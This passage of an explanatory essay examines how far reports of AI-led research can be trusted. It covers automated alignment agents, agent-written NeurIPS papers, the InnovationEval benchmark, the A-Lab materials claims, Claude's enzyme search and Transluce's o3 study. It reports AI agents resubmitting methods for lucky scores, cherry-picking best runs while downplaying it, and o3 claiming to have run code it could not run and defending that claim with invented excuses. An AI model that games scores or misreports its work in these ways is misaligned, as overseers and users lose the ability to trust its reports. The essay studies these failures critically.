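On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect, each would have had about an even chance of doing that, and the chance of all ten doing it would have been about one in a thousand.

For each problem, the team picked the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. That choice could favour a lucky method, so they also tested the chosen methods with Petri, which had played no part in the selection. Petri is a tool in which one language model talks to another and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the original model on almost every problem and length of conversation, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the conversations and judged them, and as another Anthropic model it may share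 some blind spots with the agents. But some of the benchmarks are scored by fixed rules, so the evidence does not all depend on one judge.

The highest scores seem to have been less informative. For two of the problems, the team ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. On deception, where lower is better, the original model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest several explanations, such as a limit on how safe such small models can become. The winner's lead over the mid-ranked method may also have been partly luck.

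The choice of benchmarks also mattered a great deal. In a separate run on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, the team scored the agents on only one benchmark. The winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others, so it made the model worse on one of them. An agent that reported it had fixed prompt injection would have been wrong, even though its score was genuine.

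A fixed score can also reward the wrong thing. In a week-long run on a larger model, GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring version scored 48.0, while the best acceptable one scored 21.6. The team rejected the higher-scoring version because it had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. They caught this only because they had foreseen the problem and measured refusals from the start.

Their check for lost general ability was less strict. In the main study, the models got worse at following instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These drops passed the check because its samples were too small to reliably detect losses below about 11 to 13 points. The evidence that the methods largely preserve general ability is therefore weaker than the evidence that they reduce the failures.

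The team also looked for cheating in all 1,601 attempts and found it in 39. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its problem, and none became a method the team reported. Claude Opus 4.8 again did the checking, so it may have missed some cases. The team notes that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

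### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten problems, the team also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat their comparison of the agents with human researchers as a direct one. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the team then carried out, and they never saw a score or had a chance to revise. The agents had about 150 scored attempts, and the team compared the best of these with the human ideas. The team acknowledges that taking the highest of so many noisy scores makes the agents look better than they are.

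The scoring rule probably widened the gap. If a method fails to improve one benchmark, its overall score is zero. An agent can see which benchmark caused the zero and try again, but the researchers had only one attempt. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that passed the ability check scored above zero. A fairer test would let the researchers see their scores and revise, or compare their proposals with the agents' first attempts.

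The difference in cost is perhaps more informative. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the team paid people $150 an hour. Even if the agent's ideas were worse on average, a laboratory could afford to test many more of them and have researchers improve the best, which is roughly the division of labour the team recommends.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

The other study asked agents to carry out a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. They gave an agent the central question of each paper and had the original authors grade the result. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors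 and web access.

One question was whether developers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns users when a model that makes predictions from tables, such as TabPFN, is becoming less accurate on new data.

The agents did all the engineering the research required. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a reject, and the alarm paper 1, a strong reject.

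Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected mainly to its reasoning. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent recommended a different alarm that used only the model's predictions, but Nguyen found it very close to published methods. It also did worse on real changes in data (0.60) than on artificial ones (0.76), on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

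David Africa reviewed the personality paper. He thought the agent had picked its five traits by hand, and noted that the results did not extend to a larger set. He also worried about the main measure. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then counted how many words typical of that trait the model used. This count could rise without any deeper change in the model's behaviour. Both reviewers found the papers hard to read.

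Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Nguyen reported invented results in the final papers. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers. Helper agents had invented or misstated results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. Nguyen praised the alarm paper's honesty about its limitations. But a reader who traced all its numbers to real runs could still have concluded, on very thin evidence, that an alarm based on the model's internal signals was impossible.

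The agents' good record on numbers may depend on how the team set them up. In a benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed, a judge model checked whether the numbers in agents' papers could be traced to their source, and papers by a Claude Opus 4.8 agent failed about 53% of these checks. That figure is hard to compare with what the Kirgis team found, because the tasks and software were different and the judge was itself a model. Still, the difference shows that a reader cannot assume the model's record in one setting will hold in another.

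The agents had been warned about many of the flaws the experts found. A reviewing agent that saw only the finished PDF never recommended acceptance. The main agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed better data or a new approach. They also gave too much weight to a lenient outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts, and they cited its verdict in their final reports.

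To see whether the model or its software caused the first failure, the team repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. It spent the same $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It made one clear improvement by using a dataset with a real change in it. It also reported a negative result honestly, but again made no new contribution. That makes it less likely that the first failure was specific to Claude, though the comparison covers only this one question.

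Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would have a one in four chance of failing twice. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions, and were co-authors of the study. Their bias could easily have changed a borderline decision, but scores of 1 and 2 with specific technical objections are not borderline. The study's design may have contributed to the alarm paper's overclaim, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had made no progress.

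### InnovationEval and the best of twenty runs

In October the research organisation Epoch AI published a third test, InnovationEval, which tests whether leading models can invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human researchers' method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempts achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

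The agents' reports made the results look better than they were. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show that they knew they were doing it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Epoch removed the selection that the task did not allow.

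Suppose a model scores 60% on average and a new training method doesn't change that. Individual runs vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of twenty runs will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations, or 2.8 points, above the mean. The table also covers an agent that tests the method on five datasets, each with the same average and the same independent variation.

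| What the agent reports | Expected score | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 60.0% | 0 |
| The best of twenty runs on one dataset | 62.8% | 2.8 points |
| The run with the best average over five datasets | 61.3% | 1.3 points |
| The best run for each of five datasets, averaged | 62.8% | 2.8 points |
| The chosen run, repeated with a new random seed | 60.0% | 0 |

Choosing the best run separately for each dataset, as the InnovationEval agents did, produces more than twice the false gain of choosing one run for all five. With one run, good luck on one dataset tends to cancel out bad luck on another, but this doesn't happen if the agent can take the lucky result from each. The reported average is then not the score of any single model that someone could use.

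Ordinary significance tests do not help if they ignore the selection. A single run of this useless method would beat the true average by 2.5 points or more only 5% of the time, but the best of twenty runs would do so 64% of the time. A reader who knew about all twenty runs could correct for this, or could give the original method twenty attempts too, which would remove the difference on average.

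Selection can also mislead an agent that reports everything, if it keeps building on its luckiest version. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) describes this problem in agents that improve a program or model over many rounds. It found that individual choices between versions were no better than chance and, based on independent re-evaluation, attributed the gains recorded during the search to noise.

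*AutoScientists* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for teams of agents. The system first estimates how much scores vary between runs of the same code. It accepts a new version at once if the gain is more than two standard deviations, and otherwise only if a second run with a new seed also beats the current best. In the example, two standard deviations is 3 points. A version that is no real improvement will gain more than that in about 2% of runs, but the chance that at least one of twenty such versions does so is 37%. An agent that makes many attempts would therefore need a higher threshold or would have to repeat every apparent winner. A reader is safest with an average over new runs made after the agent has finished choosing.

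### Does an outside scorer explain the difference?

One explanation for these results is that a report is safer to accept when someone other than the agent decides what counts as success. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, readers hardly need to trust the agents, because the scoring program produced the numbers. They rely instead on the people who chose the benchmarks and ran the program. The agents in the NeurIPS projects had no such program to check whether they had answered the question, so they had to judge for themselves how much a few failed experiments proved, and they did this badly.

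*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts this difficulty in much of the research needed to make AI systems safe. It argues that when work is hard for anyone to check, results could look convincing but contain serious mistakes that both people and agents miss, even if no agent is trying to deceive anybody.

InnovationEval suggests that fixing the measure is not enough. Its agents also had a number to improve, but they could choose which runs to submit. Someone else has to control that choice too, or at least know how many runs there were. The run on a single prompt-injection benchmark adds another condition, that the claim must not go beyond what the test measured. An outside score can support the claim that a method raised a particular benchmark by 20 points, but it gives much less support to the agent's explanation of why, or to a claim about benchmarks that nobody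 ran.

Another explanation is that the tasks differed in difficulty, which probably accounts for much of the difference in the quality of the work. Writing a paper fit for a leading conference is harder than improving on an untrained small model, and the agents with a scoring program also got quick feedback on hundreds of attempts. Those agents mostly adapted known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used variants of one approach, so NeurIPS reviewers might have rejected that work too.

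Difficulty explains less about whether the reports were believable. An agent can fail at a hard task and report the failure accurately, as the NeurIPS agents did for their individual experiments. The InnovationEval agents also fell far short on a hard task, but their reports overstated what they had achieved. Difficulty still matters to the reader because when real successes are rare, a larger share of the reported ones will be false. None of the three studies gave agents the same questions with and without an outside scorer and counted the false claims in each set of reports, which could separate the effect of difficulty from that of outside scoring.

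How confident a reader should be in each conclusion depends partly on sample size. Ten successes out of ten on hidden benchmarks are hard to explain by luck. The other two studies covered two research questions and one human invention, so a few more cases could change their conclusions.

The people running the studies also had views about the answer. Anthropic was testing its own model. The Kirgis team discloses that several of its members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. But both groups reported findings that did not suit them. Anthropic's team pointed out that its comparison with humans favoured the agents. The Kirgis team found no cherry-picking, though seven of the eleven colleagues who answered that question beforehand had expected some.

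The teams' views could have had more influence on which tasks they chose. Anthropic's team picked problems that already had good benchmarks, and the Kirgis team looked for questions that no benchmark could settle. Each team could have run its study honestly and still got roughly the result it expected.

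## Two laboratory findings: the A-Lab's compounds and Claude's enzyme search

The experiments in the last two sections were computations, which a sceptic with the code and enough computing power could rerun. A laboratory experiment in chemistry or biology leaves a physical sample and measurements of it. A sceptic can reanalyse the measurements, measure the sample in a different way, or make a new sample.

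Re-analysis usually takes the least work of these checks. It was enough to undermine the main claim of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of new materials. It helps less with Anthropic's claim that Claude led the discovery of an enzyme system, because much of that claim is about how the discovery was made.

### How the A-Lab decided that it had made a compound

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to make inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures, and none were in the main database of crystals that people have made.

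For each target, machine-learning models trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. If less than half of the product was the target compound, the system tried another recipe.

Everything then depended on reading the X-ray measurements correctly. The atoms in a crystal lie in regularly spaced layers. X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers a distance d apart only at angles θ that satisfy Bragg's law, where n is a whole number:

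nλ = 2d sin θ

A plot of the reflected intensity against the angle therefore has a series of peaks. Their positions depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on which atoms are present and how they are arranged. The plot for a mixture includes the peaks of every substance in it.

As Szymanski and colleagues describe it, the software interpreted each pattern in three steps:

1. A neural network compared the pattern with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds made of the same elements. A hundred versions of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random, voted on what the powder contained.
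2. A second program carried out a Rietveld refinement. It calculated the pattern that the proposed compounds should produce, then adjusted quantities such as the atomic spacing and the amount of each compound until the calculated pattern was as close as possible to the measured one.
3. The system used the resulting amounts to work out how much of the powder was the target.

People analysed the pattern by hand when the automated fit was poor.

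The second program tested the compounds that the neural network had proposed, so it was not an independent check on the network. If the network left out the right compound, its refinement could still find the best fit among the wrong ones. The pattern for the target was also a prediction, and the system had no earlier measurement of the target to compare it with.

### What outside chemists found in the same patterns

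Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised doubts on social media soon after the paper appeared. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full re-analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined all 43 compounds that the A-Lab team said it had made, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new.

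They could do this without a robot or a furnace because the A-Lab team had published its X-ray patterns. These were available to them only as plots, so they used digitising software to turn the curves into numbers. They acknowledge that this gave them poorer data than the original files, and that others might improve on their fits.

The A-Lab team had classed 36 of the 43 compounds as full successes and seven as partial ones, in which the target made up less than half of the powder. Leeman and colleagues counted four kinds of error among the 36.

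| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data so badly that it cannot identify the compound | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had set out to make | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and chemists already know a disordered version | 24 |
| The compound is what the team said, but others had already reported it | 3 |

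Many compounds had more than one of these errors. Only one of the 36, a calcium iron phosphate, had none, and other researchers had reported it before the A-Lab paper came out.

The most common error concerns disorder. In an ordered crystal, each kind of atom has its own fixed positions, while in a disordered one, two kinds share the same positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered crystals because disordered ones are hard to compute. It can therefore list an ordered version of a well-known disordered compound as a new material.

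Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed human help, is an example. The database predicted a crystal in which magnesium and nickel each had their own positions. But magnesium oxide and nickel oxide can mix in any proportion, and chemists have studied these disordered mixtures for years. The ordered crystal should produce an extra peak at about 21°, but the A-Lab's pattern lacks it.

The spacing of the atoms shows what the powder probably was. The crystal's repeat distance is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. It was 4.203 in the A-Lab's sample. If the distance shrinks in proportion to the share of nickel, that share is

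(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

Mg₃NiO₄ has one nickel atom for every three of magnesium, so nickel makes up 0.25 of its metal atoms. The laboratory had therefore combined the right ingredients in the right proportions, but the product was almost certainly the familiar disordered mixture.

Sometimes the X-rays could not distinguish the ordered version of a compound from the disordered one. Five of the claimed compounds were oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal, and chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. When the third metal is tin, the ordered and disordered crystals have almost identical patterns, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally. A good match with the predicted pattern then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it gives almost no reason to prefer the new compound over the old one.

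The worst fits were easier to fault. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the A-Lab's model left several obvious peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all of them with four known substances, two of which were leftover starting powders.

They also criticise the software's measure of success. The refinement program was designed to minimise the overall difference between the calculated and measured patterns. A small missing peak hardly affects that difference, but it can refute a claim that the atoms are in order. They say a chemist would look for the peaks that matter to the claim and ask whether known compounds could also explain the pattern.

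### The team's reply and the 2026 correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He said he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* describes the new data as evidence that the products contained the right ingredients.

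This did not answer the main criticism. A disordered mixture can contain the same elements in the same proportions as an ordered crystal. So can a partly reacted powder, if the measurement averages over the whole sample. Whether a compound is new does not depend on who analysed it, though it is reasonable to judge an autonomous laboratory by what it does unaided.

Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* (2026) more than two years after the original paper. They say they had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also re-analysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and called the other four inconclusive. The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same 36 as in Leeman and colleagues' table.

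| | Targets | Made | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab paper, 2023 | 58 | 41 (71%) | 41 claimed |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 58 | 3 (5%) | 0 |
| A-Lab correction, 2026 | 57 | 36 (63%) | No longer claimed |

The paper's title now has "inorganic" instead of "novel", but in at least the PubMed Central copy, the one-sentence summary below the abstract still credits the A-Lab with discovering 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

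The two sides now seem to agree that the original paper did not establish 41 new materials. They still disagree about how many targets the A-Lab made, partly because they define success differently. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if the product is an ordered or partly disordered version of the target, so the magnesium–nickel oxide counts. Leeman and colleagues reject this definition because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The team's definition is adequate for testing whether a robot can find a recipe for a given composition, but it is too loose for identifying new materials.

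They may also disagree less about individual samples than the totals suggest. Leeman and colleagues themselves explain the Ba₂ZrSnO₆ sample as a mixture containing 21% by weight of a disordered oxide with the target's composition. The target could be present by the corrected paper's definition, though it would be far from the main product. The A-Lab team accepts that many samples contained prominent by-products.

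The team's second analysis is better evidence than the software's original verdicts, because this time people checked whether any known compound could explain the peaks as well as the target did, and outside reviewers examined the work. The team reports that in all 36 cases only a model that includes the target fits the data satisfactorily. But the people who chose each fit had also made the original claim, so it would help if chemists from neither group repeated the analysis from the original data files.

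Susan Latturner of Florida State University told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's approach was very interesting and deserved publication. She thought a knowledgeable person would have to interpret the patterns until AI systems could account for atoms sharing positions. The same difficulty arises outside the A-Lab. In a seminar called *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) gave the example of TaCr₂O₆, which Microsoft's MatterGen predicted as a new compound. When researchers made it, it was disordered.

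### When someone has to go back to the laboratory

Re-analysis is limited to what the original experimenters measured. For one A-Lab compound, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the predicted order would produce a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. To check for that peak, someone would have to scan the powder again from a lower angle.

Sometimes a second scan would not help either, because the relevant atoms scatter X-rays too similarly to be distinguished. Chemists can then use a different technique, such as neutron diffraction. It is a good check on the original measurement because atoms that scatter X-rays similarly can scatter neutrons quite differently. Researchers have used neutron diffraction to find out how nickel shares positions with zinc or cobalt in compounds similar to some of the A-Lab's phosphates.

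Measuring an old sample again cannot show whether the recipe works. If someone put the wrong powder in a bottle, every instrument would accurately measure the wrong material. To rule that out, another laboratory has to make a fresh sample from its own ingredients.

One failed attempt to make a fresh sample would be fairly weak evidence against the original claim, because small differences in procedure can stop a reaction and an unexplained failure might be the second laboratory's fault. By the team's corrected count, only 30% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes produced their targets. Two more targets formed only after people reground the products and heated them to higher temperatures. A success with a well-identified product would be much stronger evidence for the claim, since few mistakes would produce the right crystal.

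Some AI-generated designs can be tested more directly. Anthropic had Claude design proteins to attach to particular target molecules, then worked with two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, to test them in the laboratory. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that 26.7% of one model's designs and 22.6% of another's succeeded, compared with a typical 10–15%. A reader can accept those rates without relying on Claude's account of its methods, because they come from physical tests. Comparing Claude with the people who had entered design contests for some of the same targets is harder, because Claude had access to their entries in four of the six contests. The safeguard the article mentions is an instruction.

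### What Claude's agents found in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a "novel enzyme system" in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The company calls it ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

According to a CNN report published by Scripps News, biologists at Anthropic asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases. In 21 hours, 950 agents picked out about 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. It concluded that this was a new biological system and filed a report for people to review. Anthropic says the same analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

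The pattern attracted attention because it resembles CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria that also has an array of repeated DNA sequences. Bacteria use RNA copied from this array to recognise and cut the DNA of invading viruses. Biologists adapted the system to edit genes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected ART "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Shares in some gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards.

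Nobody has shown that ART edits genes, or what it does in the virus. According to CNN, Anthropic's scientists analysed and tested the agent's finding in their laboratory but did not determine ART's function. In October the work had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the reverse transcriptase. The company claimed only the link between the enzyme and the repeats as new.

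Outside scientists mostly found the result interesting but early. Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called it "genuinely intriguing" in a quotation in Anthropic's news release. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the preliminary results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing or give a clear picture of the mechanism. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London said that most of the work lies between finding an interesting pattern and gaining useful knowledge.

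The claims in Anthropic's announcement therefore have very different support. Anyone who has the viral sequences can check that the repeats are there. Testing whether the repeats and the enzyme work together requires experiments, such as removing the repeats from a virus and seeing what changes. The link to gene editing is only a suspicion for now.

The size of the search is another reason to wait for those experiments. NDTV reports that it covered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases. Suppose an equally striking but meaningless pattern appears next to one reverse transcriptase gene in 50,000. A search of 200,000 would then find about four. Anthropic disclosed how many candidates it started with, so this isn't selective reporting, but a reader still has to allow for the size of the search. Finding the same arrangement in related viruses from separately collected samples would make chance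 a much less likely explanation.

### The Copenhagen group's earlier work

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years but had not published their work. He told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinting a New York Times article, reports that Anthropic described Claude's main contribution as identifying an array of RNA molecules and a protein associated with the reverse transcriptase. Mestre said his group had done this more than a year earlier.

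The group had also used Claude regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre said he had put unpublished analyses and dissertation drafts, including material on these enzymes, into his private account.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART. It said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Its denial about training is firmer than OpenAI's in the dispute over the mathematicians' drafts. NDTV notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

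Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. He told CNN that information about it might have reached Claude through training, or that the search might have involved more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He now thinks the second explanation is more plausible.

A finding is normally more believable when a second group also makes it, but only to the extent that the two discoveries are independent. If Mestre's drafts had led Claude to ART, the agreement between Mestre and Claude would be weak evidence that either was right to interpret the repeats as part of a biological system. There would still be no doubt that the repeats are in the DNA, because the agents would have had to find them there.

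Two groups can also share a source of error without communicating. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian news report, Mestre's group identified the RNA molecules by analysing data from a 2022 experiment. He says these are the same data that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. If contamination or a processing error in that experiment produced a misleading signal, both analyses could be wrong in the same way. A new experiment on freshly grown viruses would be a better check than a third analysis of the 2022 data.

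Mestre's statement is also testimony about unpublished work, from someone with an interest in getting credit. Dated drafts could show when his group reached its conclusions, and an outside biologist could compare the drafts with Anthropic's report. That would settle who was first much more easily than whether the drafts influenced Claude.

### Did Claude lead the work?

Anthropic said that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". That description would be misleading if the Copenhagen drafts had influenced the model, even if nobody at Anthropic knew. Without that influence, Claude could have found ART through its own search, though not first. The Copenhagen work would then support the biological finding and undermine only Claude's claim to priority.

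Both groups finding the same thing does not show that information leaked. CNN notes that research groups often converge on the same result. Both groups were studying reverse transcriptases, and the data may contain only a few arrangements as striking as ART, so two careful searches could easily find the same one.

Anthropic's statement about training addresses Mestre's first explanation but has little bearing on his second. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's report are senior molecular biologists. The lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR editing. Finkelstein thinks AI is very good at such "grunt work" when experts direct it. Sudre gives Claude more credit, because it received a broad instruction and had to judge for itself what was interesting.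 He thinks this is a real change from asking a model to analyse a particular dataset.

These assessments are compatible. According to Anthropic, people chose the family of enzymes and did the laboratory work, while an agent picked out the repeats. That is a substantial contribution, but its size depends on the agent's instructions. A request for reverse transcriptases with repeated DNA beside them would have supplied the main idea, whereas a request for interesting ones would have left a great deal to the agent. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's scientists did not describe the exact prompts they used.

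Publishing the prompts and the agents' logs would let outsiders see whether a person had pointed the agents towards the repeats. As with OpenAI's proof, this would not rule out an influence from training. To help check for that, Anthropic could repeat the search several times with the same instructions, using a model whose training data ended before Mestre's group discovered the RNA molecules. If the older model often picked out ART, there would be little reason to suspect the drafts. If it never did, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model might be worse at the task.

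## OpenAI's o3 and reports of actions that never took place

Some AI reports describe work that never happened, though nobody has suggested this of Anthropic's enzyme search. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI systems, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. Transluce's *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* describes how o3 repeatedly claimed to have run code it could not run, and defended these claims when users questioned them.

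o3 is a reasoning model, which means that it works through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. Users do not see the full chain. In Transluce's tests o3 could write a program but had no tool to run one, so its claims were unusually easy to judge. Readers normally need a log to find out whether an agent ran a program. Here, every claim to have run one was false.

### How Transluce found the claims

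Transluce collected more than 1,000 conversations. People wrote some of the prompts, and an "investigator" agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote others to try to draw out the behaviour. Transluce then screened the transcripts with automated classifiers and Docent, its tool for finding patterns in large sets of them.

Transluce found 71 transcripts in which o3 claimed that it could run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT, and copy the numbers into its answer. It also counted 352 instances in which o3 invented detailed justifications for code it had supposedly run. These counts do not show how often o3 does this in ordinary use, because many of the conversations were designed to provoke such claims. The counts may also be inaccurate, because language models did much of the screening and could have missed some cases or misread others.

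Transluce found that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, made claims similar to o3's. It also found that false claims of having used a code tool were more common from the company's reasoning models than from its GPT models.

### A prime number that was divisible by three

In one exchange, a user asked o3 for a random prime number, and it gave a long number that it claimed to have tested with a program. When the user asked how it could be sure, o3 described the test and said the statistical evidence was overwhelming.

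The user then pointed out that the number was divisible by 3. o3 agreed but did not withdraw its claim to have run a program. It said it had made a mistake copying the number from the terminal to the chat. When the user asked for the real prime, o3 replied that it had closed the Python session and the number was lost.

The number o3 gave is a multiple of 3, so the model's first account is not credible: a standard primality test would almost certainly have rejected that number. In the Miller–Rabin test, which is commonly used to find large primes, a number that is not prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is at most (1/4)²⁰, or about one in a trillion.

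o3 blamed the error on copying, which the user could not check, and said the session had closed, so the original number could not be recovered. The user had found a strong reason to reject the report, and o3 answered only with more of its own testimony. A person might make the same excuses, sometimes truthfully, because people have terminals and can miscopy a number. But anyone who knew that o3 had no way to run code could reject its whole explanation without doing any arithmetic.

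### Why would a model invent an action?

One possible cause is training that rewards an accepted answer. Suppose a model gets 1 point if a grader accepts its answer and 0 if it reports that it cannot do the task. An invented answer with even a small chance of being accepted then scores higher on average. If a rejected invention loses c points, inventing an answer scores higher on average only when the chance of acceptance is above c/(1 + c), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 points.

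A grader that checks only the final answer does not penalise a false account of how the model reached it. Transluce suggested that training with such a grader may encourage blind guessing. It also suggested that pretending to use a code tool may help a model solve some training problems, because working out what a program would print can lead to the right answer. The habit could then carry over to problems where the model cannot predict the output.

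OpenAI has tested part of this explanation on another model. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes deliberately training a model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model's scores rose under the weak grader and fell under a stronger one. This shows that rewarding answers a grader accepts can teach a model to mislead the grader, but it doesn't show that such training led o3 to invent a laptop.

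Missing reasoning might explain o3's answers when it was asked about its earlier work. In conversations with OpenAI's o-series models, the software removed the chain of thought from earlier turns before the model wrote its next reply. When the user asked how o3 had found the prime, o3's input included the number and its claim to have tested it, but not the reasoning that had produced them. It might then have written a plausible account of what it had done to fit the remaining text.

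Missing reasoning cannot explain the original claim, which o3 made before the software had removed anything. Transluce proposed the idea but did not test it. A direct test would run the same conversations with and without the earlier reasoning and count the invented explanations in each set. If the counts were similar, missing reasoning would not be an important cause.

Imitation of human writing might explain the details. A programmer who gives someone a prime number may well have run a script on a laptop and pasted in the result, and language models learn from a great deal of text by programmers. In another case, o3 claimed to have spent a weekend reading documents that it had read in 36 seconds. A person might truthfully have written the same sentence, and it is hard to see why a grader would reward a model for being slow. But training might have rewarded o3 for sounding thorough, and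 spending a weekend reading sounds thorough.

The o-series models made more of these claims than the GPT models. Both learned from human text, so imitation alone does not explain the difference. It suggests that something in the reasoning training contributed, though the models differed in other ways too. Researchers could test this by giving the same prompts to one model at several stages of training and recording when the false claims became more common.

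The three causes could also work together. The detail of the laptop could come from human writing, the reward could make an invented answer more likely, and o3 could make up the rest when asked because its reasoning was missing.

### False reports after a tool has failed

Giving a model real tools does not prevent false reports, because the tools can fail. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), a benchmark for what agents report after a failure, distinguishes two kinds of false report. In a "false success", the agent claims without support that it did something, such as reporting that tests passed when the program that runs them had crashed. In a "fabricated detail", the agent reports specific information it never received, such as the contents of a missing attachment.

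*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give dishonest answers when a tool does not return the requested value. The study counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value that the tool's output could not support, or declined to answer by citing an invented policy or limitation. The share of dishonest responses was 10.17% with neutral instructions, 14.10% with instructions like those of a deployed product, and 24.67% with the standard instructions of CrewAI, a framework for building agents.

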